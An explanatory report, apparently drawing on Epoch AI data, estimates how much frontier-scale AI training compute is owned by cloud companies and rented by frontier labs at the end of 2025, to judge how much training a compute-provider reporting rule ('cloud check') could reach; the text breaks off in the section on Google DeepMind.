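# How much frontier-scale AI training compute is rentable from cloud providers

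## What counts as frontier-scale compute, and what counts as renting it

Developers train the largest AI models on tens of thousands of specialised chips that run together for months. Some developers own the chips, and others rent them from cloud companies. Cloud companies have to track how much each customer uses in order to bill for it. One proposal for regulating AI is therefore to make them identify, report or refuse customers who use more than a set amount of computing power ("compute"). In this report, "cloud check" means a rule of this kind. How much frontier AI training would cloud checks cover?

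How much frontier-scale training compute can be rented depends a good deal on how big a training run has to be to count as frontier training, and on who counts as renting.

### Measuring compute

AI models are trained on accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. One addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. A frontier-scale run uses about 10^26 FLOP or more. Epoch AI, a research organisation, produces many of the public estimates of AI compute. The first model in its database above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, from 2023, took about a fifth of 10^26 FLOP.

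Companies run chips of different makes and ages, so the number of chips is a poor measure of their computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 peaks at 1,979 teraFLOP/s (trillion FLOP per second) in that format. Google's TPUv7 has a rated peak speed about 2.3 times as high, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 is about two-thirds of an H100e.

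H100e compares chips by the speeds on their specification sheets, but real speed depends on the work. It varies with how fast a chip can fetch numbers from memory, how well it exchanges results with neighbouring chips, and how many bits the developer uses for each number (8-bit arithmetic is faster but less precise than 16-bit). A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put a year's growth in the capacity to run AI agents at 4.6 times, against 2.6 times for 8-bit capacity. This distortion would cancel out in a comparison of owners with renters if everyone used the same chips, but OpenAI runs mostly on Nvidia GPUs, Google mostly on its own TPUs, and Anthropic on a mixture with a great deal of Trainium. Some of any difference in H100e between them may therefore be an artefact of the unit.

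### How many chips a frontier run needs

To size a run, divide its total FLOP by what one chip delivers in the time available:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × seconds)

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chip sustains over the whole run, and 40% is a reasonable working value. The peak speed needs some care. Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 lists 1,979 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, but with an asterisk. The figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a model's numbers, and without it the speed is half as high, as the University of Tübingen's *H100* page explains. That leaves 989 teraFLOP/s. (The H100's 8-bit speed without sparsity happens to be 1,979 as well, so the same number turns up with two meanings.)

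In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, an H100 at 40% utilisation performs 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore needs about 32,500 H100s, and a run of 5 × 10^26 about 162,500.

These chip counts can be reduced. Extending the run to 180 days halves them, and so does switching to 8-bit arithmetic if utilisation doesn't fall. With both changes, 10^26 FLOP would need about 8,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that training runs are lengthening by about 1.4 times a year, which would bring frontier runs to a full year around 2029. The chips also don't have to be in one place. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters, and Google did the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

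The largest training run with a public compute figure is Grok 4, xAI's model of mid-2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. The formula gives 162,500 chips for a 90-day run of that size. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the run used 246 million H100-hours, or about 114,000 chips for 90 days. Together, the two estimates imply that each chip sustained about 57% of its 16-bit peak, compared with the 40% the formula assumes. xAI may have done better than 40% or done part of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, or one of the estimates may be off. Both rest largely on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague. Either number of chips would have fitted inside Colossus 1, xAI's first large data center in Memphis, which had about 200,000 GPUs of the H100's generation by February 2025.

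Josh You, one of the organisation's researchers, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a bigger run, of 10^27 FLOP, would need at least 200,000 chips, and likely more. The formula gives 325,000 chips in 16-bit arithmetic and half that in 8-bit, so the two estimates agree reasonably well.

Developers publish neither the closed models of 2026 nor the details of their training, and there seems to be no estimate of the training compute from a developer or from Epoch AI. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) noted that developers often treat the number as proprietary. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Another year at that rate after Grok 4 would mean a run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, or some 800,000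 H100s for 90 days. But individual models can be far from the trend. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. It is also unclear whether some older models exceeded 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI lists Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 but labels the figure speculative, with a probable range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

### The fleet and the run

A company's whole fleet is usually many times larger than the cluster it uses for one run. Meta, the best-documented case, owned over 700,000 H100e at the end of 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, and in late 2024 it built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier models. Yet it trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s, and Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest run it disclosed in 2025, on 32,000, which is under 5% of the fleet. Much of the rest ran the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Meta's users. Even the size of the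 cluster is a poor guide to how much compute a run used. By the formula, 32,000 H100s are almost exactly enough for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, but Epoch AI's preliminary estimate for Behemoth is 5.2 × 10^25.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and that other labs show the same pattern. Labs also use compute for inference, the running of finished models for users, which took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. A lab's total compute is therefore a poor guide to how many frontier-scale runs it carries out, though it does limit how many it could. This limit matters most for the largest runs. Josh You estimated that a single run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, at a time when he put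 the company's total at about 500,000.

### From hourly rental to in-house compute

Epoch AI uses "renting" to mean that the user owns none of the chips or data centers involved, though the industry calls this buying cloud capacity. The term covers very different arrangements, which are easiest to understand in order of how much control the user has.

**Hourly rental** gives the customer the least control. The vendor Spheron offers H100s on demand, billed by the minute with no contract. The customer chooses what to run, and the provider can cut off access at any point. A cloud check fits this arrangement best because providers already charge by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into total operations, as Egan and Heim (2023) pointed out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. The 10^26 run in the example above would appear on the bill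 as about 70 million chip-hours. However, the company that sends the bill may not own the chips. Microsoft gets some of its capacity from neoclouds, younger cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that mainly rent out AI chips, and Epoch AI notes that Microsoft then rents this capacity to its own customers.

With **reserved capacity**, the customer commits to a number of chips for a fixed period, often years, and can plan around them. In 2024, xAI trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle. By September of that year it also had 100,000 GPUs of its own running in Colossus 1, and it later trained Grok 4 on its own chips. Epoch AI thinks there is a good chance that xAI kept using the Oracle cluster through 2026.

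A **dedicated lease** is a multi-year contract that gives one customer sole use of a cluster, or a whole campus, owned by a cloud company. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Amazon built the campus for Anthropic, which is presumably the sole or predominant user, so it is close to being Anthropic's own cluster in everything but legal ownership. A cluster can also be leased through more than one company. According to a 2025 entry in Epoch AI's database of AI supercomputers, the plan for part of the campus at Abilene, Texas, was for Oracle to lease the cluster and sublease it to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. Under that arrangement, a law imposing duties on "the cloud provider" would have had to specify whether that was Oracle or Microsoft.

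**In-house compute** means chips used by the company that owns them or by its own AI division. A cloud check is awkward here because the provider and the customer belong to the same firm. Google is one of the hyperscalers, the five largest US owners of data centers. The others are Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and all five except Meta run large cloud businesses. Google's finance chief has said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025. Not all of that half is rented, because it includes most business use of Gemini, the model family of Google's own lab DeepMind, as well as chips that Google rents to Anthropic, a competitor. Google has also signed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX, which acquired xAI, with payments starting in October 2026.

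Meta, finally, uses its own chips in-house and doesn't run a cloud, but it has also signed contracts to rent capacity from CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius, so a check limited to cloud companies could still cover some of the compute it uses. Meta may become a seller too. Axios' *Meta stock soars as Mark Zuckerberg explores cloud business* (2026) reports that CoreWeave's shares fell by almost 14% and Nebius's by 17% on the day news broke of Meta's plans to sell compute to outsiders. Meta had not launched a public compute service when eWeek's *Meta AI Compute Plans Raise Big Cloud Questions* appeared in July 2026. SpaceX had already agreed that May to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, which turned one of the best-known examples of a developer's own cluster into a rented one.

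Partly for this reason, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, avoid the word "cloud", which they take to describe a business model rather than the activity of supplying compute. They use the term "compute provider" instead, and include firms, such as Meta, that mainly supply themselves. They think an AI company should not be able to escape the rules by calling its usage internal. Egan and Heim had been more tentative the year before, treating in-house compute as a possible extension of their scheme that needed more research. The phrase "cloud provider" leaves open whether in-house compute counts, which greatly affects how much training a rule could reach.

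### Owned by clouds, rented by labs, free for a newcomer

Statements about how much AI compute is "in the cloud" can refer to any of three quantities:

- the chips that cloud companies own
- the chips that frontier labs rent
- the chips that a new customer could still obtain

"Frontier labs" means the five developers for which comparable estimates exist: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The rented share is the part of their combined compute that another company owns.

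A chip can fall under one of these headings and not another. A cloud company owns the Trainium2 chips at Project Rainier and a frontier lab rents them, but newcomers cannot. A cloud company also owns the TPUs on which DeepMind trains Gemini, but no lab rents them. A newcomer can rent an idle H100 from an hourly vendor, although no frontier lab uses it. The chips in Colossus 1 now count towards the rented share, but whether they count as cloud-owned depends on whether SpaceX has become a cloud company.

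The totals therefore differ widely. Hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute, but most AI compute probably does not go to frontier labs, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* argues, so counting the clouds' chips greatly overstates what those labs rent. OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all the compute they use. If long contracts have already taken the chips, the amount available to a newcomer could be close to nothing, even if the clouds own and the labs rent enormous amounts. A government that wants to monitor the existing labs through their cloud providers needs to know what share of the labs' compute is rented. Spare capacity matters more if the government is worried about an unknown developer with money but no chips.

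## Who owns the chips: estimates from chip sales

Companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they buy, but chipmakers publish their revenue. Epoch AI therefore estimates ownership by working out how many chips the manufacturers have sold and dividing them among the buyers. It released the results in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and has since corrected them.

By this estimate, the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But Meta had no cloud business, and the other four kept some of their chips for internal use. The share that belonged to cloud companies and served outside customers was therefore smaller, probably between 40% and 65%. The range is wide mainly because nobody outside Microsoft and Amazon seems to know how much of their compute they use internally.

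### Splitting Nvidia's sales

Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, so most of the work in estimating ownership is dividing those chips among buyers. Dividing Nvidia's revenue by average chip prices from press and analyst reports gives a number of chips, which is then converted into H100e using each model's specifications.

The next step is to find the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's sales. Nvidia gives a figure in most quarters, but the label changes. For the quarter to July 2024, it attributed about 45% of its data-center revenue to "cloud service providers". In the first half of 2025, the figure was about 50% for "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI's *Methodology* takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia reported slightly over 50% for "hyperscalers", which its finance chief said meant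 the top five, so the group now included Meta. Fifty per cent without Meta corresponds to about 60% with it, so the hyperscalers' share fell at the end of 2025, although the reported figure hardly changed.

Nvidia also sells many chips to companies such as Dell and Supermicro, which build them into servers for other customers. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's percentages refer to the final buyers. This seems right, because so much hardware passes through these companies that the hyperscalers could hardly have bought half of the total directly.

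To divide the hyperscalers' half among the individual companies, Epoch AI relies on two analyst estimates. Bloomberg's analysts estimated each company's share of Nvidia's total revenue up to January 2025: Microsoft 19%, Meta 9.3%, Amazon 7.5% and Google 5.6%. Omdia, a market research firm, counted the chips each company bought in 2024:

- Microsoft: 485,000
- Meta: 224,000
- Amazon: 196,000
- Google: 169,000
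- Oracle: 125,000

Omdia's estimate of Nvidia's total sales is well below Epoch AI's, so Epoch AI uses only the proportions between the companies. If the five companies account for 45% of Nvidia's revenue, Omdia's counts give Microsoft 18%, Meta 8.4%, Amazon 7.4%, Google 6.3% and Oracle 4.7%. For the four companies that both firms cover, the two splits agree to within about a percentage point. Data-center sales made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, and hyperscalers presumably don't buy gaming cards, so their shares of data-center revenue are higher, at about 21% for Microsoft, 11% for Meta, and 8% each for Amazon and Google.

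Epoch AI had no new analyst breakdowns by company for 2025, so it adjusted the older ones to fit Nvidia's statements. The 2024 shares of Microsoft, Amazon and Google add up to 37%, and Oracle's was probably below 8%, so the four large clouds must have gained at least five points to reach 50%. Epoch AI estimated 21% for Microsoft, about 13% for Meta, about 9% each for Amazon and Google, and 7–8% for Oracle. For the last quarter, it scaled all five down to a total of 53%.

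These adjustments matter more than their size suggests because most of the Nvidia compute in the end-2025 totals was shipped in 2025, the year with the least evidence on who bought the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much compute that year as in 2024.

### Checking the split against capital spending

Hyperscalers' quarterly capital spending provides a check on these estimates, although the companies don't report how much of it goes on AI chips. The check works best for Microsoft and Meta, which buy most of their AI chips from Nvidia. If Meta's share of Nvidia's data-center revenue had stayed at 11% through 2025, Nvidia's chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending just as Meta was spending more on AI. Epoch AI raised its figure because a share of 13–14% avoids this unlikely decline. However, a direct estimate from the spending figures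 gave Meta only 11% and Microsoft 18%, so the evidence for the increase is not strong.

Oracle's capital spending in 2025 was about half of Meta's (roughly $35 billion against $72 billion). But Oracle leases its data centers and spends the "vast majority" of the money on equipment, so Epoch AI gives it more than half of Meta's share. Capital spending is a much weaker check on the estimates for Google and Amazon, because Google also pays for data centers full of TPUs and a large part of Amazon's spending goes on warehouses. Both companies could also have cut back on Nvidia chips as they made more of their own. Epoch AI thinks a large cut is unlikely, partly because The Information reported in January 2025 that each had placed orders worth at least $10 billion for Nvidia's new Blackwell chips.

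There is one further correction, because hyperscalers pay less per chip. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports a discount of 5–10% compared with neoclouds. If hyperscalers make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, the number of chips they receive per dollar, relative to the average buyer, is:

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at one half, this comes to between 1.03 and 1.06, so Epoch AI raises the hyperscalers' chip counts by 3–6%.

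### Chips from other makers, and other owners

Ownership is easier to estimate for Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Neither company is known to have sold any before 2026, so Epoch AI assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon. TPUs supply almost 4 million (confidence interval 3.1 to 4.5 million) of Google's roughly 5 million H100e.

This rule will stop working for TPUs. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of TPUv7 chips from Broadcom, which designs them with Google, and would own them rather than rent them from Google. Epoch AI interprets Broadcom's statements as a plan to deliver about a gigawatt's worth in 2026, which would be around 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100e.

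In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Trainium2 from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million, according to the *Changelog* (2026) for its chip sales data. It had been inferring the number from deployments at Project Rainier and switched to Amazon's own disclosures. At two-thirds of an H100e per chip, the revision removed about 0.7 million H100e, equal to more than a quarter of the total compute Amazon now appears to own.

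AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, accounts for a small part of the total. Omdia estimated that Meta bought about half of AMD's main AI chip in 2024 and Microsoft about 30%. Epoch AI treats both shares as high-end estimates, because it would be unusual for two companies to buy 80% of a product. Epoch AI leaves out the chips Meta and Microsoft design themselves, because there are far fewer of them than of Google's or Amazon's. But Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, so Epoch AI's total for Meta is probably a little low.

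For xAI, Epoch AI uses the capacity of the company's data centers instead of chip sales. For China, it adds up the weaker chips that Nvidia and AMD made to comply with US export controls, the A100s that Nvidia sold there before the controls, and everything Huawei produced. It now counts smuggled chips separately. Smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into China during 2024 and 2025. The upper end would be four times Epoch AI's median estimate for Nvidia's official sales to China since 2022.

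### CoreWeave's fleet

CoreWeave publishes enough for a separate estimate. In a March 2025 filing to US regulators, it reported 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts (MW) of power capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 MW a year later. It therefore added 197,000 GPUs and 290 MW in 2024, or 1,472 watts per added GPU. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server and its networking account for the remainder. Epoch AI gets almost the same result, 1,454 watts, from the specifications of Nvidia's servers.

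In 2025 CoreWeave reported its power capacity each quarter but no GPU counts. Capacity grew by 490 MW during the year, to 850 MW. Epoch AI converts this increase into GPUs using 2,080 watts per B200 and 2,258 watts per B300, the two Blackwell models. It assumes that CoreWeave installed the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling outside China, with a delay between sale and installation that shortened from about three months to five weeks. This adds about 247,000 GPUs, for a total of 497,000 GPUs or 781,000 H100e.

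The 90% interval runs from 758,000 to 805,000, which is probably too narrow because it doesn't allow for CoreWeave having bought a different mix of chips. The total is consistent with the company's 2025 revenue of $5.1 billion. At $2 an hour for the older chips, $3 for the newer ones and 80% use, a fleet of this size would have earned $4.93 billion that year.

Chips that CoreWeave had bought but not yet plugged in bring the total to about 852,000 H100e. Epoch AI describes the unplugged chips as 79,000 GPUs, but its totals allow for only about 23,000 GPUs, so the 79,000 may be in H100e.

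### The totals at the end of 2025

The figures for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle come from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), a news article on the dataset's release. The article's figures for Google and Meta match Epoch AI's, but it mistakenly describes Amazon as using AMD chips instead of Nvidia chips.

| Owner | Million H100e | Share of world | Main basis of the estimate |
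|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 | 25% | TPU production, share of Nvidia sales |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 | 17% | Share of Nvidia sales |
| Amazon | about 2.5 | 13% | Share of Nvidia sales, Trainium volumes |
| Meta | about 2.3 | 11% | Share of Nvidia sales, some AMD |
| Oracle | just over 1 | 5% | Share of Nvidia sales |
| CoreWeave | about 0.85 | 4% | Disclosed GPU counts and megawatts |
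| xAI | about 0.55 | 3% | Data-center capacity |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | about 1 | just over 5% | Export-version chips, Huawei output |
| Everyone else | about 3.3 | about 17% | Remainder |
| World | about 20 | 100% | Chip sales |

According to Epoch AI, the hyperscalers' combined share rose from 63% in the first quarter of 2024 to 71% by the end of 2025. The series starts in 2024 because the dataset covers TPUs only from 2023, and totals built on less than a year of past data were unstable. Some of the increase went to Meta, so the figures overstate the growth in compute owned by cloud companies. The rise may not have continued, because Nvidia's other customers were growing faster than the hyperscalers in the last quarter of the series.

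Network World reported the hyperscalers' share as "more than 60%", and an Epoch AI newsletter put it at about two-thirds, up from around 60% at the start of 2024. The launch announcement now gives "over 70%". Most of the difference probably comes from double counting. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the ownership data, the dataset included Oracle's Nvidia chips under both Oracle and "Other" until 15 April 2026, which inflated the world total by about a million H100e. Correcting the total from 21 million to 20 million raises the hyperscalers' share, at 14.2 million H100e, from 68% to 71%. Epoch AI also estimates that the hyperscalers own around 60% of Nvidia's chips, a separate figure that excludes TPUs and Trainium.

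Not all of the 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. Nvidia books revenue when it delivers to the first customer, often a server maker, and the chips can take weeks or months to reach a data center and start running. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100e were running if the delay averages one quarter, and about 12 million if it averages two. The delay would hardly affect the owners' shares if it were the same for everyone. But the xAI figure mostly counts chips already running, while the others count chips sold, so xAI's share is probably a little too low.

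Manufacturers had sold about 12 million H100e by mid-2025. According to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit capacity mentioned earlier covers the following year, so the total by mid-2026 would be about 31 million. The split by owner runs only to the end of 2025, because figures for the next quarter were not yet final when Epoch AI calculated the shares.

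### How much belongs to companies that rent it out

The compute that cloud companies rent out is the hyperscalers' 71%, minus three groups of chips and plus two others. The table below shows the running totals.

| Step | Million H100e after this step | Share of world |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 14.2 | 71% |
| Take away Meta (2.3) | 11.9 | 60% |
| Add CoreWeave (0.85) | 12.8 | 64% |
| Add other neoclouds (0.8 to 2.5) | 13.6 to 15.3 | 68–76% |
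| Take away Google's non-cloud half (2.5) | 11.1 to 12.8 | 55–64% |
| Take away a quarter to a half of Microsoft's and Amazon's chips (1.5 to 3) | 8.1 to 11.3 | 40–56% |

Removing Meta and adding CoreWeave are fairly safe steps, but the range of 0.8 to 2.5 million H100e for other neoclouds is a guess. Their chips are part of the 3.3 million H100e that belong to "everyone else". That total also includes Tesla's 120,000 H100e and the smuggled chips, and subtracting these leaves 1.6 to 2.9 million. Epoch AI thinks neoclouds may own a majority of the remaining Nvidia compute, so the low end of the range is half of 1.6 million and the high end is most of 2.9 million.

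The other evidence on neoclouds is mixed. CoreWeave has cited a third-party estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the US and Europe combined, which would leave those 15 with less than 0.85 million H100e between them. But 15% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025 came from what it calls "sovereign AI", a marketing term for projects that build up a country's own AI capacity. Neoclouds outside the US own many of these projects. Oracle's 7–8% of Nvidia's sales corresponds to just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025, so 15% would be about a million over the same period. Some of the countries Nvidia names, such as Canada and Singapore, are outside CoreWeave's comparison. Together, these figures make the very bottom of the range look unlikely.

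Applying the finance chief's figure of one half to Google's chips assumes that the cloud business and the rest of the company use a similar mix of TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. The cloud half also includes business use of Gemini, so counting all of it overstates how much compute customers can rent.

The last step, deducting the chips Microsoft and Amazon use internally, is the weakest. The two companies own about 6 million H100e, or 30% of the world's total. Epoch AI divides hyperscalers' chip use into renting to customers, supplying their own AI labs, and running AI features in their products, but describes the ranking of the three as "quite unclear". It does think that Microsoft's and Amazon's labs use much less compute than Google's and Meta's, which is a reason to expect their internal share to be lower. The assumed internal share of a quarter to a half only illustrates how much this could matter.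 With no internal use, the estimate would stay at 55–64%.

Microsoft, Amazon and Google all run other developers' models on their own chips and charge customers for the output. It is unclear whether to count this cloud business as rental, because the customers can't use the chips to train a new model.

The calculation leaves out two smaller groups of chips. Epoch AI doesn't divide China's chips among companies, so the total excludes any that Chinese clouds rent out. It also excludes Colossus 1, because xAI was still using it in-house at the end of 2025. Anthropic now rents its roughly 300,000 H100e, which would have added about 1.5 percentage points. Microsoft rents computing capacity from neoclouds and resells it to its own customers, but this doesn't cause double counting because each chip is counted only under its owner.

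### Owners, users and clusters

The dataset assigns a rented chip to the cloud company that owns it, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear. Chinese companies also use more than their 5% share, because they reportedly rent US chips in data centers outside China. US export rules still allowed this in early 2026. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is an Oracle customer.

Epoch AI also assigns ownership without strict legal criteria. It counts Colossus 2, xAI's second large data center in Memphis, as xAI's, although outside investors own part of it. Meta's planned Hyperion data center will also have joint owners. A cloud check would have the same problem here as with the Abilene sublease.

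The totals also include many chips that are not in a cluster large enough for a frontier-scale run, and nobody seems to know how many. Epoch AI tracks large data centers separately, but its list covers less than half of the world's AI compute. Some owners concentrate their chips at one site. Oracle appears to have put about half of the Nvidia compute it bought in the first three quarters of 2025 in a single campus in Texas. But if several dozen smaller neoclouds share 0.8 to 2.5 million H100e, the average company has tens of thousands, probably spread over more than one site. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs 32,500 H100e, which would be most of the fleet for many of these companies. The same run would take eight months at a site the size of xAI's small data center in Atlanta, which reportedly has about 12,000 GPUs, if those GPUs were H100s.

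## How much the frontier labs use, and how much of it they rent

Ownership figures don't show how much compute each frontier lab uses, so Epoch AI published separate estimates of usage in September 2026. They imply that the labs rented about 50% of the compute they used at the end of 2025, though anything from 40% to 60% is plausible.

Here, a lab "uses" a chip if the chip is running and available to the lab, even if it sometimes sits idle. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) draws each uncertain input at random from a plausible range, repeats the calculation many times, and reports the median result. The 90% interval leaves out the highest 5% and the lowest 5% of results.

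| Lab | Million H100e, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Starting point of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips, and a judgement about DeepMind's part |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips, and a judgement about the lab's part |
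| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Known data centers in Memphis |

The SpaceXAI figure comes from the launch announcement. The documentation has 0.64 million, a difference too small to matter here.

### OpenAI: from gigawatts to chips

Of the five labs, only OpenAI has published its total capacity over several years. It gave the figures as electrical power: 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Converting these to H100e requires knowing what the power figures cover and which chips OpenAI was using.

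IT power is the power drawn by a data center's servers and networking. Cooling and other losses can make the whole facility's power 1.1 to 1.7 times as high. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that OpenAI meant IT power, which is what technology companies usually quote. If OpenAI meant the whole facility's power, it would have had just over a million H100e, which seems too low given its spending. With small allowances for rounding and error, the model estimates OpenAI's IT power at 1.95 GW, with an interval from 1.44 to 2.29.

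OpenAI rents its Nvidia GPUs on long contracts, so those it adds in one year are still in its fleet the next. Epoch AI assumes, as it did for CoreWeave, that each year's additions had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales outside China, after a delay for installation. An H100 uses about 1,453 watts, so a megawatt powers about 690 H100e. A GB200, a Blackwell chip, uses about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, or 1,210 H100e per megawatt. The compute estimate depends heavily on how quickly OpenAI got Blackwells.

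A simplified version of the calculation goes year by year:

| Period | Power added (MW) | Chips | H100e per MW | H100e added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To end of 2023 | 200 | A100s and H100s | about 515 | 103,000 |
| 2024 | 400 | H100 generation | about 690 | 275,000 |
| 2025 | 1,300 | Two-thirds of the power to Blackwells | about 1,030 | 1,340,000 |
| Total | 1,900 | | | about 1.72 million |

The first row is Epoch AI's own estimate for 2023. The two-thirds in the third row follows from an assumed fleet mix at the end of 2025 of about 1.5 H100-generation chips for every Blackwell. The full model gives 1.74 million.

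OpenAI's spending provides a check that doesn't use the power figures. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If spending grew steadily, OpenAI was paying about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the spending to chips using rental prices from the time and gets 1.64 million H100e, with an interval from 1.14 to 2.41 million. At $24 billion a year, that is about $1.70 per H100e-hour, slightly more than the $1.30 to $1.60 that SemiAnalysis found for three-year rentals in August 2025. The difference seems reasonable because OpenAI signed some of its contracts when prices were higher.

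According to Nvidia's annual report, an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. This may be OpenAI, which describes itself in the same words.

The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the power figures give 384,000 H100e and the spending figures 506,000. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because they describe a particular date, while a year's spending has to be converted into a rate for December.

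Both estimates probably leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them might raise OpenAI's total by up to a quarter. These chips run frontier models, but OpenAI probably can't move them to research.

### Anthropic: a competitor's estimate

OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW of compute capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI had an obvious reason to understate the figure, since it was promoting its own lead in compute, as the journalist taekim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Epoch AI's estimate ranges from 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

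About half of the power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide about 754 H100e per megawatt, compared with 977 for a mixture of Nvidia GPUs and TPUs. An even split averages 865 H100e per megawatt, so 1,377 MW provides 1.19 million H100e. The total doesn't change much with Trainium2's share of the power, falling from 1.30 to 1.11 million H100e as that share rises from 20% to 80%.

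The capacity of individual sites supports a total of this size. Anthropic uses Project Rainier's Indiana campus, which has about 470,000 H100e, and probably an Amazon site in Mississippi, which has about 200,000 more. It also rents Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere.

The spending figures fit the memo less well. According to The Information, Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, or 42% of what OpenAI spent, yet the memo puts its power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests several explanations, including that Anthropic's chips were cheaper and that most of its growth came late in the year.

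Anthropic has since filed an S-1, the prospectus US companies publish before going public, and its accounts support the second explanation. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives compute costs of $2.33 billion for the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. If the total for 2025 was $6.8 billion, Anthropic spent about $4.5 billion in the second half, nearly twice as much as in the first. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, which leaves about $3.35 billion for the first quarter.

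Interpolating between these figures gives a rate of roughly $11.7 billion a year at the turn of the year. If that paid for 1.19 million H100e, the average price was about $1.12 per H100e-hour. This is below the SemiAnalysis prices, which were for Nvidia chips; Trainium and TPUs tend to be cheaper. At the Nvidia prices, the same money would have paid for only 0.83 to 1.03 million H100e, so Anthropic may have had somewhat less compute than the median estimate. If it had 0.9 million H100e, the rented share would be 48% instead of 50%.

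The estimate for the end of 2024 uses only spending because there is no power figure. Spending at a rate of $3.6 billion a year, at $1.95 per H100e-hour, gives 209,000 H100e. The S-1's figure of $2.33 billion for the following six months, a rate of $4.7 billion a year, fits this reasonably well.

### The labs inside Google, Meta and SpaceX

Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which about 69%, or 3.4 million, was probably running. Estimates of how much of this served DeepMind are mostly guesswork. The best evidence is the finance chief's statement that about half served the cloud business, but it is unclear whether she meant half of the power, the money or the computing speed.

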